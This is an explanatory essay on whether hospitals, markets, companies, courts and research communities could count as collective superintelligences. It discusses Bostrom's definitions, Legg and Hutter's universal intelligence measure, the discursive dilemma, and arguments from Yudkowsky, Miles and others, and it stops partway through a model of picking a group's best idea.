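# Collective superintelligence: whether coordinated groups of people could count as superintelligent

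## What counts as a collective superintelligence

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across a wide range of fields. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Companies, governments and research communities already do things that none of their members could do alone, but it is not obvious whether that makes them superintelligent or just large.

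AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of ways in which groups outdo individuals, uses the example of a hospital, which treats many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there could. The surgeon cannot read a tissue sample as the pathologist can, the pathologist cannot anaesthetise a child, and neither could keep the wards staffed over a holiday weekend. Yet a patient with almost any illness gets competent treatment. The hospital could equally be described as one superhuman intellect made up of people or as several hundred ordinary intellects whose work is well coordinated. Which description is right depends largely on what "superintelligence" means, and some published definitions determine the answer regardless of what a hospital can do.

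### Bostrom's two definitions

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among which he counted social skill, general wisdom and creativity in science. A chess program fails this test however well it plays, because it does only one thing. Bostrom left open whether the intellect is conscious and whether it is a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. A system of many parts can therefore qualify in principle, but Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community, partly because he did not regard them as intellects.

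Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, separately defines a collective superintelligence as a system of a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Such a system must outperform every existing cognitive system, not just the best human brains, as in 1998. Bostrom evidently meant to include organisations among the existing systems, since he also wrote that any present-day collective intelligence would need a very great degree of enhancement to become a collective superintelligence.

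Katja Grace objected to this in *Superintelligence 5*, her notes for an online reading group she ran on the book. Superintelligence is usually defined by a fixed standard, roughly that of greatly outperforming a human in virtually all domains. The collective definition seemed to her to mean greatly outperforming present collectives, which have been improving for a long time. If the threshold differs between machines and groups, or rises as groups improve, it is hard to see how the concept could be very useful. Anyone who expects something special to happen when a machine reaches a certain level of intelligence should, on the face of it, expect something similar when an organisation reaches that level.

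The objection is serious, and the word "current" is also odd. Taken strictly, it means no existing group can ever qualify, because no system can vastly outperform itself. If it means "current in 2014", a group that has improved enormously since then would qualify. Either way, the 2014 definition helps little with the hospital or anything else that already existed when Bostrom wrote.

### Speed, number and quality

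Bostrom distinguished three forms a superintelligence might take. *Speed superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, defines the first as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, a companion entry by Pablo and Leo, defines the second as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom's analogy is the difference between humans and other animals, or between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it. The third, a collective superintelligence, gets its power from the number of its members and the way they work together, so adding members or organising them better can improve it.

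These forms suit different tasks. A collective does best on parallel tasks, which people can split up and do at the same time, and gains little on serial tasks, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Grace gave the example of searching for a single fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only somewhat sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to complement each other. A collective also has to spend resources on communication among its parts. She concluded that a comparable speed superintelligence could do at least as well as a collective at anything. The only counterexample she thought of was the variety of knowledge and approaches that people bring to a group, and she discounted it because a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another.

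If she is right, "collective" describes a means of getting faster or better results, not a third way of being more intelligent. Anyone who claims that a group is superintelligent therefore has to specify which of these the group achieves. Ten identical hospitals treat ten times as many patients as one, but we would not call them ten times as intelligent.

Bostrom partly answered worries about the differences between the forms by separating what a system can do directly from what it can do by building something else. The three forms differ in their direct reach, the tasks each can carry out itself. But their indirect reach is the same, because any of them could eventually create the other two. For example, a collective superintelligence that met a problem with too many sequential steps for it to handle could design a very fast machine to solve it.

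He made that claim about systems that are already superintelligent. It would be too broad if extended to ordinary groups. A research community that will one day build a superintelligent machine would already have the machine's abilities within its indirect reach, and so, perhaps, would the person who founded the community. Comparing groups with individuals is therefore informative only if the comparison concerns direct reach.

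### Intelligence as performance across many tasks

Comparing a hospital with a surgeon also requires a definition of intelligence that does not presuppose a brain. *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), provides the best-known candidate, which condenses psychologists' definitions into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." On this view, reasoning, planning and learning matter because of what they achieve. Any other capacity with the same effect would count just as much, including capacities that no human has. The psychologist Lewis Terman's definition, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", is harder to apply to a hospital because we would have to establish whether a hospital thinks.

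Performance here means acting in the way most likely to succeed given what is known, even if the action fails on a particular occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player has learnt to say yes, but the man secretly plans to shoot a player who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, because the player had good reason to expect it to succeed. Similarly, a company's growing rich on one lucky bet is little evidence of its intelligence.

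In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns the reward by correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an agent that notices the bias and adapts can earn more.

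Legg and Hutter write $\pi$ for the agent, which is simply a rule that gives the probability of each action in the light of everything that has happened so far, and $\mu$ for the environment. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. They admit only environments in which the total can never exceed 1, so that the sum stays finite and nobody has to choose how heavily to discount the future. The universal intelligence of the agent is then

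$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, that is, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. In words: find out how well the agent does in every environment, give simple environments more weight than complicated ones, and add up the results. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

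Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, scores very low on this scale because it gets almost no reward outside chess, which is one environment among infinitely many. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would rank above it.

The formula does not depend on what is inside the agent. Legg and Hutter say that $\pi$ could be anything, even a person pushing buttons on a keyboard, and ten people voting on which button to push also amount to a rule that leads from past events to actions. Anything that takes in and gives out information in pursuit of goals can have a score. In principle, the measure can therefore place a hospital and a surgeon on the same scale, which is its main attraction for anyone who wants to know whether a group could be superintelligent.

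The comparison is harder to apply in practice because somebody has to decide what counts as the group's action. A hospital has managers who issue instructions, but it is much less clear what a scientific field "does" when half of it disagrees with the other half. The comparison also ignores speed, because it proceeds in turns. A committee that needed a month for each move would score as well as a person who made the same moves immediately, and a mind that made the same choices as a person a thousand times faster would score no higher than that person.

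The weighting causes a more serious difficulty. It gives minute weight to each environment that takes a long description, and these include the things large organisations do best, such as running a hospital or designing an airliner. An organisation's score would depend heavily on very simple games, at which one attentive person may already do about as well as anyone can. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition. Anyone who drops this weighting must choose another, and the choice could well decide whether companies rank above or below their own employees. Nobody can check the ranking by calculation either, because $K$ is not computable and can only be approximated. The measure still offers the general idea that intelligence is breadth of performance, regardless of what the performer is made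 of.

### Collective intelligence in the strict sense

"Collective intelligence" is an older and looser phrase than "collective superintelligence". Scholars increasingly use it as a broad term across many disciplines, as *What Is Collective Intelligence?* observes, and if it covers any ability of a group to perform cognitive tasks then every group that functions has some. The strict sense requires more. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, a study of a large online society of AI agents, write it as an inequality:

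$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_{i} f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is what member $i$ produces when working alone on problem $x$, $\mathcal{I}$ is how the members interact, and $g$ is what the group produces. The group has collective intelligence if its result is better than the best result any member produces alone.

Suppose that three friends enter a quiz with ten questions, and that alone they would get six, five and four right. A team score of eight satisfies the inequality. A score of six does not, since the friends could have stayed at home and sent the strongest player. (Six is still above their average of five, which is why reports that a group "beat its members" need careful reading.)

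Li and colleagues add that the group must do this without a predefined hierarchy or protocol, because they wanted to know whether collective intelligence arises spontaneously among the agents. This condition would exclude nearly every hospital and company, and for human organisations only the inequality matters.

They also require a shared scale for measuring the individuals and the group, and the choice of scale can change the result. In another example from AI Impacts, ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. They easily satisfy the inequality if the scale is patients seen per week, even if they have never met. But if they work separately, they do no better than the best of them at helping any given patient recover. The first result is hard to credit as collective intelligence because, as Li and colleagues remark, agents that never read one another's output are equivalent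 to independent agents.

A group that satisfies the inequality on a sensible scale has still shown far less than superintelligence, because it only has to outperform its own members on a single problem, by any margin.

### Four standards

The definitions so far imply four different standards that a group might meet.

1. The average-member standard: the group does better than its typical member.
2. The best-member standard: the group does better than its most able member working alone. This is collective intelligence in the strict sense.
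3. The every-individual standard: the group does far better than any human being, inside the group or outside it, in nearly all fields. This is Bostrom's standard of 1998, leaving aside his requirement that the candidate be an intellect.
4. The every-organisation standard: the group does far better than every existing organisation as well, across many general fields. This is his standard of 2014 for collectives.

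A group that meets the best-member standard on a task also meets the average-member standard. It may still fall far short of the every-individual standard. For example, a club of weak chess players can outplay its best member and still lose to any professional.

Whether the hospital passes depends on the standard. It can treat a far wider range of illnesses than its average or even its best member of staff. (On a single rare tumour, the hospital's opinion may simply be that of its leading oncologist, in which case the group only equals its best member.) No physician anywhere could treat as wide a range, so within medicine the hospital has a fair claim to surpass every individual. But the every-individual standard covers practically every field, and the hospital fails it because it does not prove theorems or negotiate treaties. It also fails the every-organisation standard, and would do so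 even if only medicine counted, because other hospitals are as good.

No group today can meet the every-organisation standard, however large, because even the most capable organisation in the world cannot be far more capable than itself. A future organisation might meet it, but some writers on AI rule out even that possibility. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a superintelligence as something that could perform intellectual feats beyond any human "or even collection of humans", and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires an artificial superintelligence to exceed large collectives of human experts. Under the wording of *Keep the Future Human*, no group of people could ever qualify, because anything it achieved would be something a collection of humans can do.

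Under the every-individual standard, by contrast, a group's size makes a real difference. The world's research community works in nearly every science at once, and no individual comes close to that range. It is much less clear whether the community also outdoes the best individuals in general wisdom, social skill or writing. AI Impacts leaves open whether large organisations still fall short of a single human on some measures, and notes that people use "written by a committee" as an insult.

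## The case that human institutions are already superintelligent

The simplest view of collective superintelligence is that it already exists. Institutions such as hospitals, governments and markets do more than any person can, so we should call them superintelligent even though they have no single brain. The strongest form of the argument has five steps.

1. A system's intelligence consists in what it can do, whatever it is made of.
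2. In many fields, institutions do things that no individual can do.
3. So in those fields institutions are more intelligent than any individual.
4. Those fields together make up nearly every intellectual field.
5. So institutions are superintelligent.

The first step is Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence as performance. Plenty of evidence supports the second step, and AI Impacts goes as far as the third, describing human organisations as possibly "a kind of superhuman intelligence". The fourth step, from "superhuman" to "superintelligent", is easy to overlook because the words sound alike. An institution could be superhuman at many things, as a forklift truck is at lifting, without being superhuman at nearly everything. The writers who come closest to this view stop at different steps, and some would reject its conclusion.

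### What it takes to make a pencil

AI Impacts illustrates the second step with *I, Pencil*, a 1958 essay by the American writer Leonard Read about how many people it takes to make one pencil. Loggers fell the cedar, and millers cut and dry it. Miners dig graphite on another continent, and someone at the factory has to know how much clay to add to make the lead hard enough. The metal band and the eraser have their own suppliers. Each of these skills takes a long time to learn, and the loggers' saws depend on steelmakers who may never think about pencils.

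Nobody in a pencil's supply chain knows how to make one from scratch, although somebody knows how to do each step. In principle, a patient person could interview them all and write down most of what they know. So far, the group's knowledge is just the sum of its members' knowledge, and its advantage is that no one person has time to learn it all.

The group's ability to adjust is more impressive. Suppose a flood closes a large graphite mine and the price of graphite rises from $600 to $900 a tonne. A firm that makes lubricants switches to a substitute. The pencil factory has no substitute, so it pays the higher price and tries to waste less. Neither firm has to know about the flood or the other firm. The remaining graphite goes mostly to buyers who are willing to pay more because they cannot easily do without it. This is roughly how someone with a list of all the users of graphite and their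 alternatives would allocate it, though nobody has such a list.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) traces this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices summarise economic relations too complex for anyone to grasp. Buyers and producers need to know only the price. A central planner who wanted the same result would have to collect facts from thousands of firms, including some that the firms work out only when the price changes.

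This is good evidence that a group can solve a problem that none of its members could solve or even state in full, but much weaker evidence of general intelligence. The pencil industry is about as specialised as a chess program. The market system as a whole is involved in almost everything people sell, but its role is always to set prices and distribute goods, not to design products such as the pencil.

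### Markets and bureaucracies as artificial intelligences

Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, argues that all three belong in one category. Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, points out that people invented each of them to process information faster, more accurately and in larger quantities than a human mind can. All three reduce the world to narrow, standard inputs, such as prices, pixels or ticks on a form, then look for patterns in those inputs or check whether a new case fits an existing pattern. A passport office can deal with millions of applicants because its clerks only have to compare a few entries on a form with a rule.

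Danzig also thinks that we tend to call a system intelligent when we cannot see how it reaches its results, and to dismiss a system we can fully predict as "just computation". Stock markets are hard to predict, and newspapers give inconsistent explanations of the previous day's prices. But unpredictability seems a poor sign of intelligence, since the weather is hard to predict too. His stronger argument is that markets and bureaucracies turn information into decisions that people value.

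Danzig's claim is more modest than his title suggests. He thinks intelligence is "in the eye of the beholder" rather than an objective fact, and that a definition is worth adopting if it helps us understand something. He wanted to understand machine learning, and he used markets and bureaucracies as analogies for it. He was recommending a way of looking at institutions, so a reader who finds it unhelpful has not made a factual mistake.

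Danzig also denies that markets and the lower levels of bureaucracies can understand causes, which is one of the most important things human minds do. They only find correlations. In Danzig's example, Johannes Kepler spent four years trying to fit the orbits of the planets to a shape and found that an ellipse worked, but he did not know why. Isaac Newton explained it about two-thirds of a century later. Similarly, a market sets prices for wheat and for Rembrandts in the same way, with no theory of either. In a bureaucracy, any conceptual thinking comes from the senior people who supervise it. Danzig therefore calls these systems "remarkably smart and remarkably stupid".

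A superintelligence would have to outdo the best human minds at both explanation and correlation. So if Danzig is right, markets and clerical bureaucracies fail at the fourth step. His argument does not rule out the research community, which exists largely to explain things, but he does not argue that it is superintelligent either.

Other writers use similar language with similar caution. DeLong's *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025) calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems, much as the novelist Charles Stross has described corporations, but adds that they are not artificial intelligences in the sense that neural networks are. Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) compares modern institutions with the small communities that preceded them. Fairly recently, a person might have been unable to work with someone from a village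 twenty miles away, because they had no shared way of communicating or organising what they knew. Markets and state bureaucracies made such cooperation ordinary. This was a very large gain, but only in coordination, which is one field among many.

### Are institutions agents?

Markets fit awkwardly with a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because they have no goals of their own. Companies and governments are better candidates. Bach (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Organizational Intelligence*, argued that corporations, governments, churches and universities are intelligent agents more powerful than individual humans, as summarised by Sotala (2012) in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. On this view, an artificial general intelligence (a machine with roughly the breadth of a human mind) would be another agent of this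 sort. It would add to the power of organisations but would not introduce anything different in kind.

This goes further than Danzig, because it treats an organisation as something that has aims and pursues them. But an organisation can be more powerful than a person without being more intelligent. Sotala himself distinguishes intelligence from "optimization power", an agent's overall ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on its allies and resources. A government with an army and a treasury can defeat a much cleverer opponent who has neither. To find out how much of its success is due to intelligence, we would have to compare it with an individual who had the same money and legal authority, and staff who carried out instructions but did none of the thinking. The government would probably still run a country better, since no individual could read all the paperwork, but its lead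 would be smaller than it is over someone without those resources.

Sotala also doubts that organisations and digital minds differ only in degree. For example, organisations can add people but cannot make them think faster, and they cannot design new mental faculties as a digital mind might.

Bach's later writing makes the 2010 claim harder to defend. In *The Age Of The New Machines*, Bach (2015) expected artificial minds to "radically outperform human minds in every respect". He also expected their motives to come, at least at first, from the organisations and people that used them, which fits the earlier view that organisations would remain the agents that matter. But he thought machines would replace administrators, scientists and military strategists. A company that handed nearly all its thinking to machines better than people in every respect would seem to become a different kind of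 entity, even if it kept its name and business model.

Farrell and colleagues also compare AI with institutions, but they draw almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that large AI models resemble markets and bureaucracies, and that none of these is best understood as an intelligent agent. A market price leaves out most of what people know about a product, and gross domestic product leaves out most of what happens in an economy, but both are useful summaries. A large AI model similarly produces usable summaries of an enormous body of human writing and images. In each case it is individual people who perceive the world, build new models of it, revise them and think of new goals. Without these abilities, Farrell and colleagues say, the institutions "would have no purchase".

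These authors claim only a likeness, which does not support the view that institutions are superintelligent. They say we easily treat markets and states as agents because agents are easier to think about, much as storytellers use invented characters to pass on information. Shalizi (2025), one of the four, describes large language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". *AI as social technology*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists all-knowing bureaucracies and markets that suddenly become self-aware among the stories its authors find unimpressive.

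Someone who believes in superintelligent institutions could reply that a brain can do nothing without its neurons, yet nobody concludes that the neurons are intelligent and the brain is not. The comparison is imperfect because employees, unlike neurons, have theories and ambitions, so they could be the source of a company's intelligence. But a board of directors can agree on a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone, and it is odd to attribute that plan to any one director.

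The disagreement is about the first step. If intelligence is only performance, it does not matter whether the people or the organisation did the thinking. If intelligence requires an agent that forms its own beliefs and goals, a market does not qualify, and each company or government needs a separate argument.

### The argument from accumulated culture

A second argument questions whether we know what an individual could do alone, as the comparison between institutions and individuals has so far assumed. A mathematician working alone still uses a language, a system of numerals and many theorems that she did not invent, and she learned most of her methods from teachers and books. Without these, she would have the same brain but could probably not do much mathematics.

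The AI researcher François Chollet made this argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He held that a human brain achieves little by itself and that most human intelligence lies outside it, in the tools and knowledge of a civilisation. He saw little reason to expect a single machine to rapidly make itself far more intelligent, since no single human brain built the civilisation that made its achievements possible. It follows that comparing a machine with "a human" is misleading unless we specify how much of civilisation the human can use. Farrell and colleagues similarly say that the ability to learn from other people's experience is arguably the secret of human evolutionary success.

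History supports part of this case. Since the Upper Palaeolithic, people have developed agriculture, conquered diseases and sent robots to Mars, yet there is little evidence that the genetic plan of the human brain has changed. If the brain is much the same, something outside the individual brain must explain most of these advances.

Bostrom's 2014 book gives some evidence against this view. He agreed that technological civilisation depends on humanity's enormous advantage in collective intelligence, but argued that not all distinctively human abilities do. Many of these abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, but much less developed in chimpanzees and dolphins that humans have trained intensively, or in ants, which live in large, well-ordered societies. Bostrom concluded that human achievements depend to a significant extent on particular features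 of the human brain. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he added that comparing humans with other apes shows that minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences.

The obvious reply is that even an isolated band inherits culture from its ancestors. Its children learn a language that nobody in the band invented, and the adults teach them which plants to eat and how to make tools. The band shows that people can have many human abilities without cooperating with millions of living contemporaries, but not that they could have them without inherited culture. Testing that would require people who grew up with no culture at all, and they would be poor evidence because they would also have grown up without normal care.

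The trained chimpanzees are harder to explain away, because they have human teachers and still do not learn what a human child learns, so culture is not enough without the right kind of brain. A brain like ours also needs the right culture, since the people of the Upper Palaeolithic had more or less the same brain and could not do calculus. Because human intelligence depends on both, asking what share is due to each makes as little sense as asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

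The argument from culture therefore refutes the view that an educated person's abilities are the product of one brain, but it helps the case for superintelligent institutions less than it first seems to. An institution easily outperforms a person with no inherited culture, but so does any schoolchild who can do long division. Its lead over an educated person with a library and a computer is smaller, because that person already uses much of what other people have discovered. Only the second comparison is useful, because a definition based on the first would count every schoolchild as superintelligent.

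The comparison with chimpanzees also suggests a possible limit on human institutions. No number of chimpanzees, however well organised, would produce a theory of gravity. Similarly, there may be problems that no organisation of human minds could solve, and we cannot rule this out from what institutions have achieved so far.

### From many fields to nearly every field

The fourth step must extend the argument from "many fields" to "nearly every field". Its best defence is that an institution contains its members. A university that employs the world's best mathematician can hand her any theorem that needs proving. If it also employs the best historian and the best chemist, it seems to be at least as good as the best individual in each of the three fields, and it can do even better on problems that span two of those fields.

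This works only if the university sends the problem to the right person and recognises a good answer. Large organisations often fail at this. For example, an engineer may spend a year on a problem that a colleague has already solved. Even when it works, the university's proof is just the mathematician's proof, so it does not meet the every-individual standard.

The result also depends on how broadly we define a field. If mathematics is one field, the world's mathematicians together far outperform any individual, because they prove more theorems in more branches than anyone could read, but if each theorem counts as its own field, the community often does no better than the one person who proved it. Broad fields favour groups because they contain more work to divide up, and there is no neutral way to decide how broad a field should be.

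One way round this is to ignore quantity and ask whether the group produces single pieces of work that no individual could. An airliner passes this test, since its design needs more expertise than anyone could acquire in a lifetime. So does a large hospital's treatment of a patient with several serious illnesses, where the surgeon relies on the pathologist's findings to plan an operation and the anaesthetist may have to change the plan. A novel probably does not pass, since few people would expect a hundred novelists writing one book together to produce something far better than the best of them could write alone. Much the same seems true of a joke or a tactful letter of condolence. These are mental tasks too, and some of them fall under the social skill and general wisdom that Bostrom's 1998 definition explicitly includes.

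Civilisation as a whole has the necessary breadth that no single institution has, but it is much less like a system that acts. Knowledge that exists somewhere in a civilisation does not help unless it reaches the people who need it. Even institutions built to gather information can miss what matters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks had far more financial data than any individual could have read. But as Farrell and colleagues describe, the banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instabilities behind the crisis were building up.

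Failures like this make it hard to claim that institutions are far better than the best human minds in nearly every field, though they do not show that institutions are stupid, since those minds make bad mistakes too. Eliezer Yudkowsky's thresholds, which depend on whether an outside observer can spot a system's mistakes, would be even harder to meet. The evidence supports the first three steps for large projects that people can divide into specialised parts. Calling that superintelligence means giving up the requirement of breadth, and a chess computer would then also count unless there were some other reason to exclude it.

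## The case that no existing human group qualifies

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and several later writers on AI deny that any existing company, government or research community is superintelligent, but their reasons differ. In 1998 Bostrom held that such groups are not minds. His 2014 definition excludes them by requiring a collective superintelligence to be far better than any group that existed when he wrote. Yudkowsky accepts that companies are intelligent but argues that they make mistakes a superintelligence would not. These arguments are independent of one another, and only Yudkowsky's relies much on how well groups perform.

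### Whether a group is an intellect

Bostrom argued in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligent because they are "not intellects" and because they perform much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, he said, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

The example fits the scientific community better than it fits companies. A person who calls an airline to ask whether a cello can travel in the cabin gets the airline's answer within minutes. Bostrom could reply that the caller has spoken only to an employee, but an airline also flies its planes through employees, and we still say that the airline flies them. The scientific community has no one who can answer on its behalf in this way. A geologist can report what most geologists think about a fault line, but she cannot commit the others to that view.

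Even so, the airline does not converse better than a person. Although it has thousands of staff, a caller talks to only one of them, who is about as quick and tactful as she would be at home. In conversation a company at best equals its most able member, which counts against it under the every-individual standard. Bostrom also stated, without argument, that companies are not intellects, but this limit on conversation does not explain why.

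His own definition rules out some obvious explanations of why companies don't qualify. It can't be because they lack consciousness, since he left open whether a superintelligence is conscious. It also can't be because their parts are in different places, since he allowed a network of computers to qualify. He may have meant that an intellect has beliefs and goals of its own, whereas in a company only the members do.

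The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit disagree with that view of companies. They think an agent is anything that has goals and acts on them according to how it represents the world, and that an organised group can do this. One objection is that "the company believes demand will fall" is only shorthand for what most of its directors believe. List and Pettit answer with the discursive dilemma, a voting problem in which a group's beliefs can't simply be what most of its members believe.

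### The discursive dilemma

Suppose that three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and not otherwise. The judges disagree:

| | Was there a contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

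Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority view in the bottom row is contradictory. If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote on the two premises and let those results decide liability, he loses. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), who had earlier named this the doctrinal paradox, point out that in such cases the outcome depends on which voting procedure the court chooses. They add that the problem can arise in any group of three or more people whose decision breaks down into at least two smaller ones. A board might vote that demand is high enough for a new factory and that building costs are low enough, but still vote not to build it.

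A cleverer way of counting votes does not remove the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that, on connected questions like these, no procedure can meet all of the following conditions:

- it works for every combination of opinions that the members might consistently hold (universal domain);
- it counts every member's opinion equally (anonymity);
- it applies the same rule to every proposition (systematicity);
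- it always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.

A court that votes only on the premises stays consistent by giving up systematicity, because it votes on the contract and the breach but not on liability.

The court then finds the defendant liable although two of its three judges think he is not. If liability depended on three conditions and each judge rejected a different one, every condition would pass by two votes to one, and the court would find him liable although no judge thought he was. In such cases, "the court thinks he is liable" cannot mean that most of the judges think so. List and Pettit argue that any group under pressure to be consistent will sometimes have to hold a view that most of its members reject, and this is their main reason for treating such groups as agents in their own right.

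*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes using the record of the US Supreme Court to test whether the Court has a mind of its own. When the Court faces a discursive dilemma, its stated reasoning can include a premise that only a minority of the justices supported. If later cases give these premises as much force as reasoning that a majority supported, that would imply that the Court has a mind of its own. If the majority's reasoning has more force, we can understand the Court well enough by counting justices. However, the test measures how later judges treat the Court, and they might treat it as having a mind because that is convenient.

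Strategic voting raises a different difficulty for group agency. Suppose Judge A believes that the defendant did not break the contract, but sees that a vote on the premises will go against him. She votes that there was no contract, though she does not believe this. A majority now rejects the contract, and the defendant wins. To explain the court's finding, we have to know what Judge A wanted, and supposing that the court has a mind does not help. This weakens group agency as an account of how the court reached its view, but the court still has a view, which binds the defendant and which later courts may follow.

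### Whether agency is enough

If an intellect needs only beliefs and goals, a well-organised group can be one. By this standard, a village cricket club with a constitution and a committee is also a group agent. But organising people this way adds very little intelligence. A court differs from its judges only in having a rule for combining their votes. A clerk could apply that rule, and it adds no legal knowledge to what the judges already have.

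We might also expect an intellect to bring together what it knows and reason from it. The court does worse by this standard. In the original case, only Judge C accepts both premises behind the court's verdict. In the case with three conditions, nobody accepts all of them. We could say that the court has drawn a conclusion that none of its members drew, or that nobody has done the thinking to support it. The example does not show which description is better.

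Bostrom's argument for excluding human groups is persuasive for the scientific community and for markets, because they have no procedure for settling on a common view. It is much weaker for companies, courts and governments, which may well be intellects. To count as superintelligent under his definition, however, they would also have to be much smarter than the best human brains.

### The word "current"

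Bostrom's 2014 definition requires a collective superintelligence to outdo every "current" system, which excludes existing groups without any need to study them. By "current" he meant the early twenty-first century, so a future group could qualify by far surpassing the level of that period, even if its rivals had done the same.

He also wrote that humanity's collective intelligence has grown by very large factors, and that its present level could be regarded as "approaching superintelligence" relative to the Pleistocene, which ended about twelve thousand years ago. "Approaching" is a surprising word, because the perhaps few million people alive at the end of the Pleistocene lived in small groups and had no writing, let alone universities or vaccines. If that difference only approaches the threshold, a group today would have to improve enormously to reach it.

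The general definition of superintelligence in the same book is easier to meet. It covers intellects that greatly outperform "the best current human minds" across many general domains. Bostrom conceded that this definition was vague, as Wilks (2019) notes in a critical lecture on AI risk. It also uses the word "current", but it compares intellects with human minds rather than with other organisations. A group could therefore in principle meet the general definition without being a collective superintelligence, if other groups were equally good.

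In Katja Grace's reading group, one participant objected that the definition obscures the fact that humanity today is clearly "superintelligent" relative to any individual human, and that Bostrom expressed little interest in the difference in power between them. Humanity eradicated smallpox, for example, which no individual could have done. A reader who learns from the definition that no collective superintelligence exists might not notice that something this much more powerful than an individual already does.

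The same participant suggested that Bostrom drew the line where he did because he was interested in systems that might both become unbeatable by their rivals and improve themselves explosively. Walmart and South Korea have much more generality and more power to achieve goals than any living person, the participant said, but neither is likely to do either of these things. Grace replied that the usual arguments for an explosion of machine intelligence do not seem to depend on the machine being software, so anyone who exempts organisations has to explain why. She thought such explanations were not hard to find.

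The 2014 definition is reasonable for someone who wants a word for a new and possibly dangerous kind of system, but it cannot be evidence about existing groups. If we defined a giant as a person far taller than anyone alive in 2014, there would by definition have been no giants in 2014, but we would have learnt nothing about how tall people were.

### Superhuman at aircraft, ordinary at Go

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, compares companies with superintelligences in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He grants that companies, because they consist of people, can reason about any subject and understand human psychology well enough to try to deceive us. He also considers them strongly superhuman at parallel tasks. Boeing's best airliner, for example, is probably far superior to the best one any single Boeing engineer could design.

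Yudkowsky then imagines a company the size of Microsoft that had to play Go in 2010. It could find its strongest player and let him choose the moves, but it would probably not play far above his level, and it would lose to the world champion. He also cites Garry Kasparov's win at chess against a very large team. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. In his view, a company is usually a worse strategist than its smartest employee, and often seems worse than its chief executive.

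Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, similarly distinguishes superhumanly broad intelligence from superhumanly high intelligence. His example is SpaceX, which can design a better rocket than any individual engineer and so is superintelligent within rocket design. But superintelligence in one domain is not enough, since a calculator has it in arithmetic. SpaceX owes its success largely to specialisation. One engineer understands engines, another aerodynamics, and others know about structures and electronics. Together they have a broader range of skill than any one person could have, though none of them need be better at engines than the best engine designer.

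The AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser also thought breadth was the problem. According to *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, he did not count organisations as potential superintelligences because they are less versatile than human beings. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view that a company can do more or less anything its staff can do. Perhaps Muehlhauser had in mind what organisations actually do rather than what they could do. A supermarket chain does not compose music, for example, but that may be because it would not be profitable.

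For tasks that nobody can divide up, such as thinking of a good strategy, a group can still ask everyone for an idea and choose the best. Miles built a simple model of this. The quality of one person's idea follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the group always recognises its best idea. If the ideas are independent, the expected quality of the best one is

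$$100 + 20\,e_n$$

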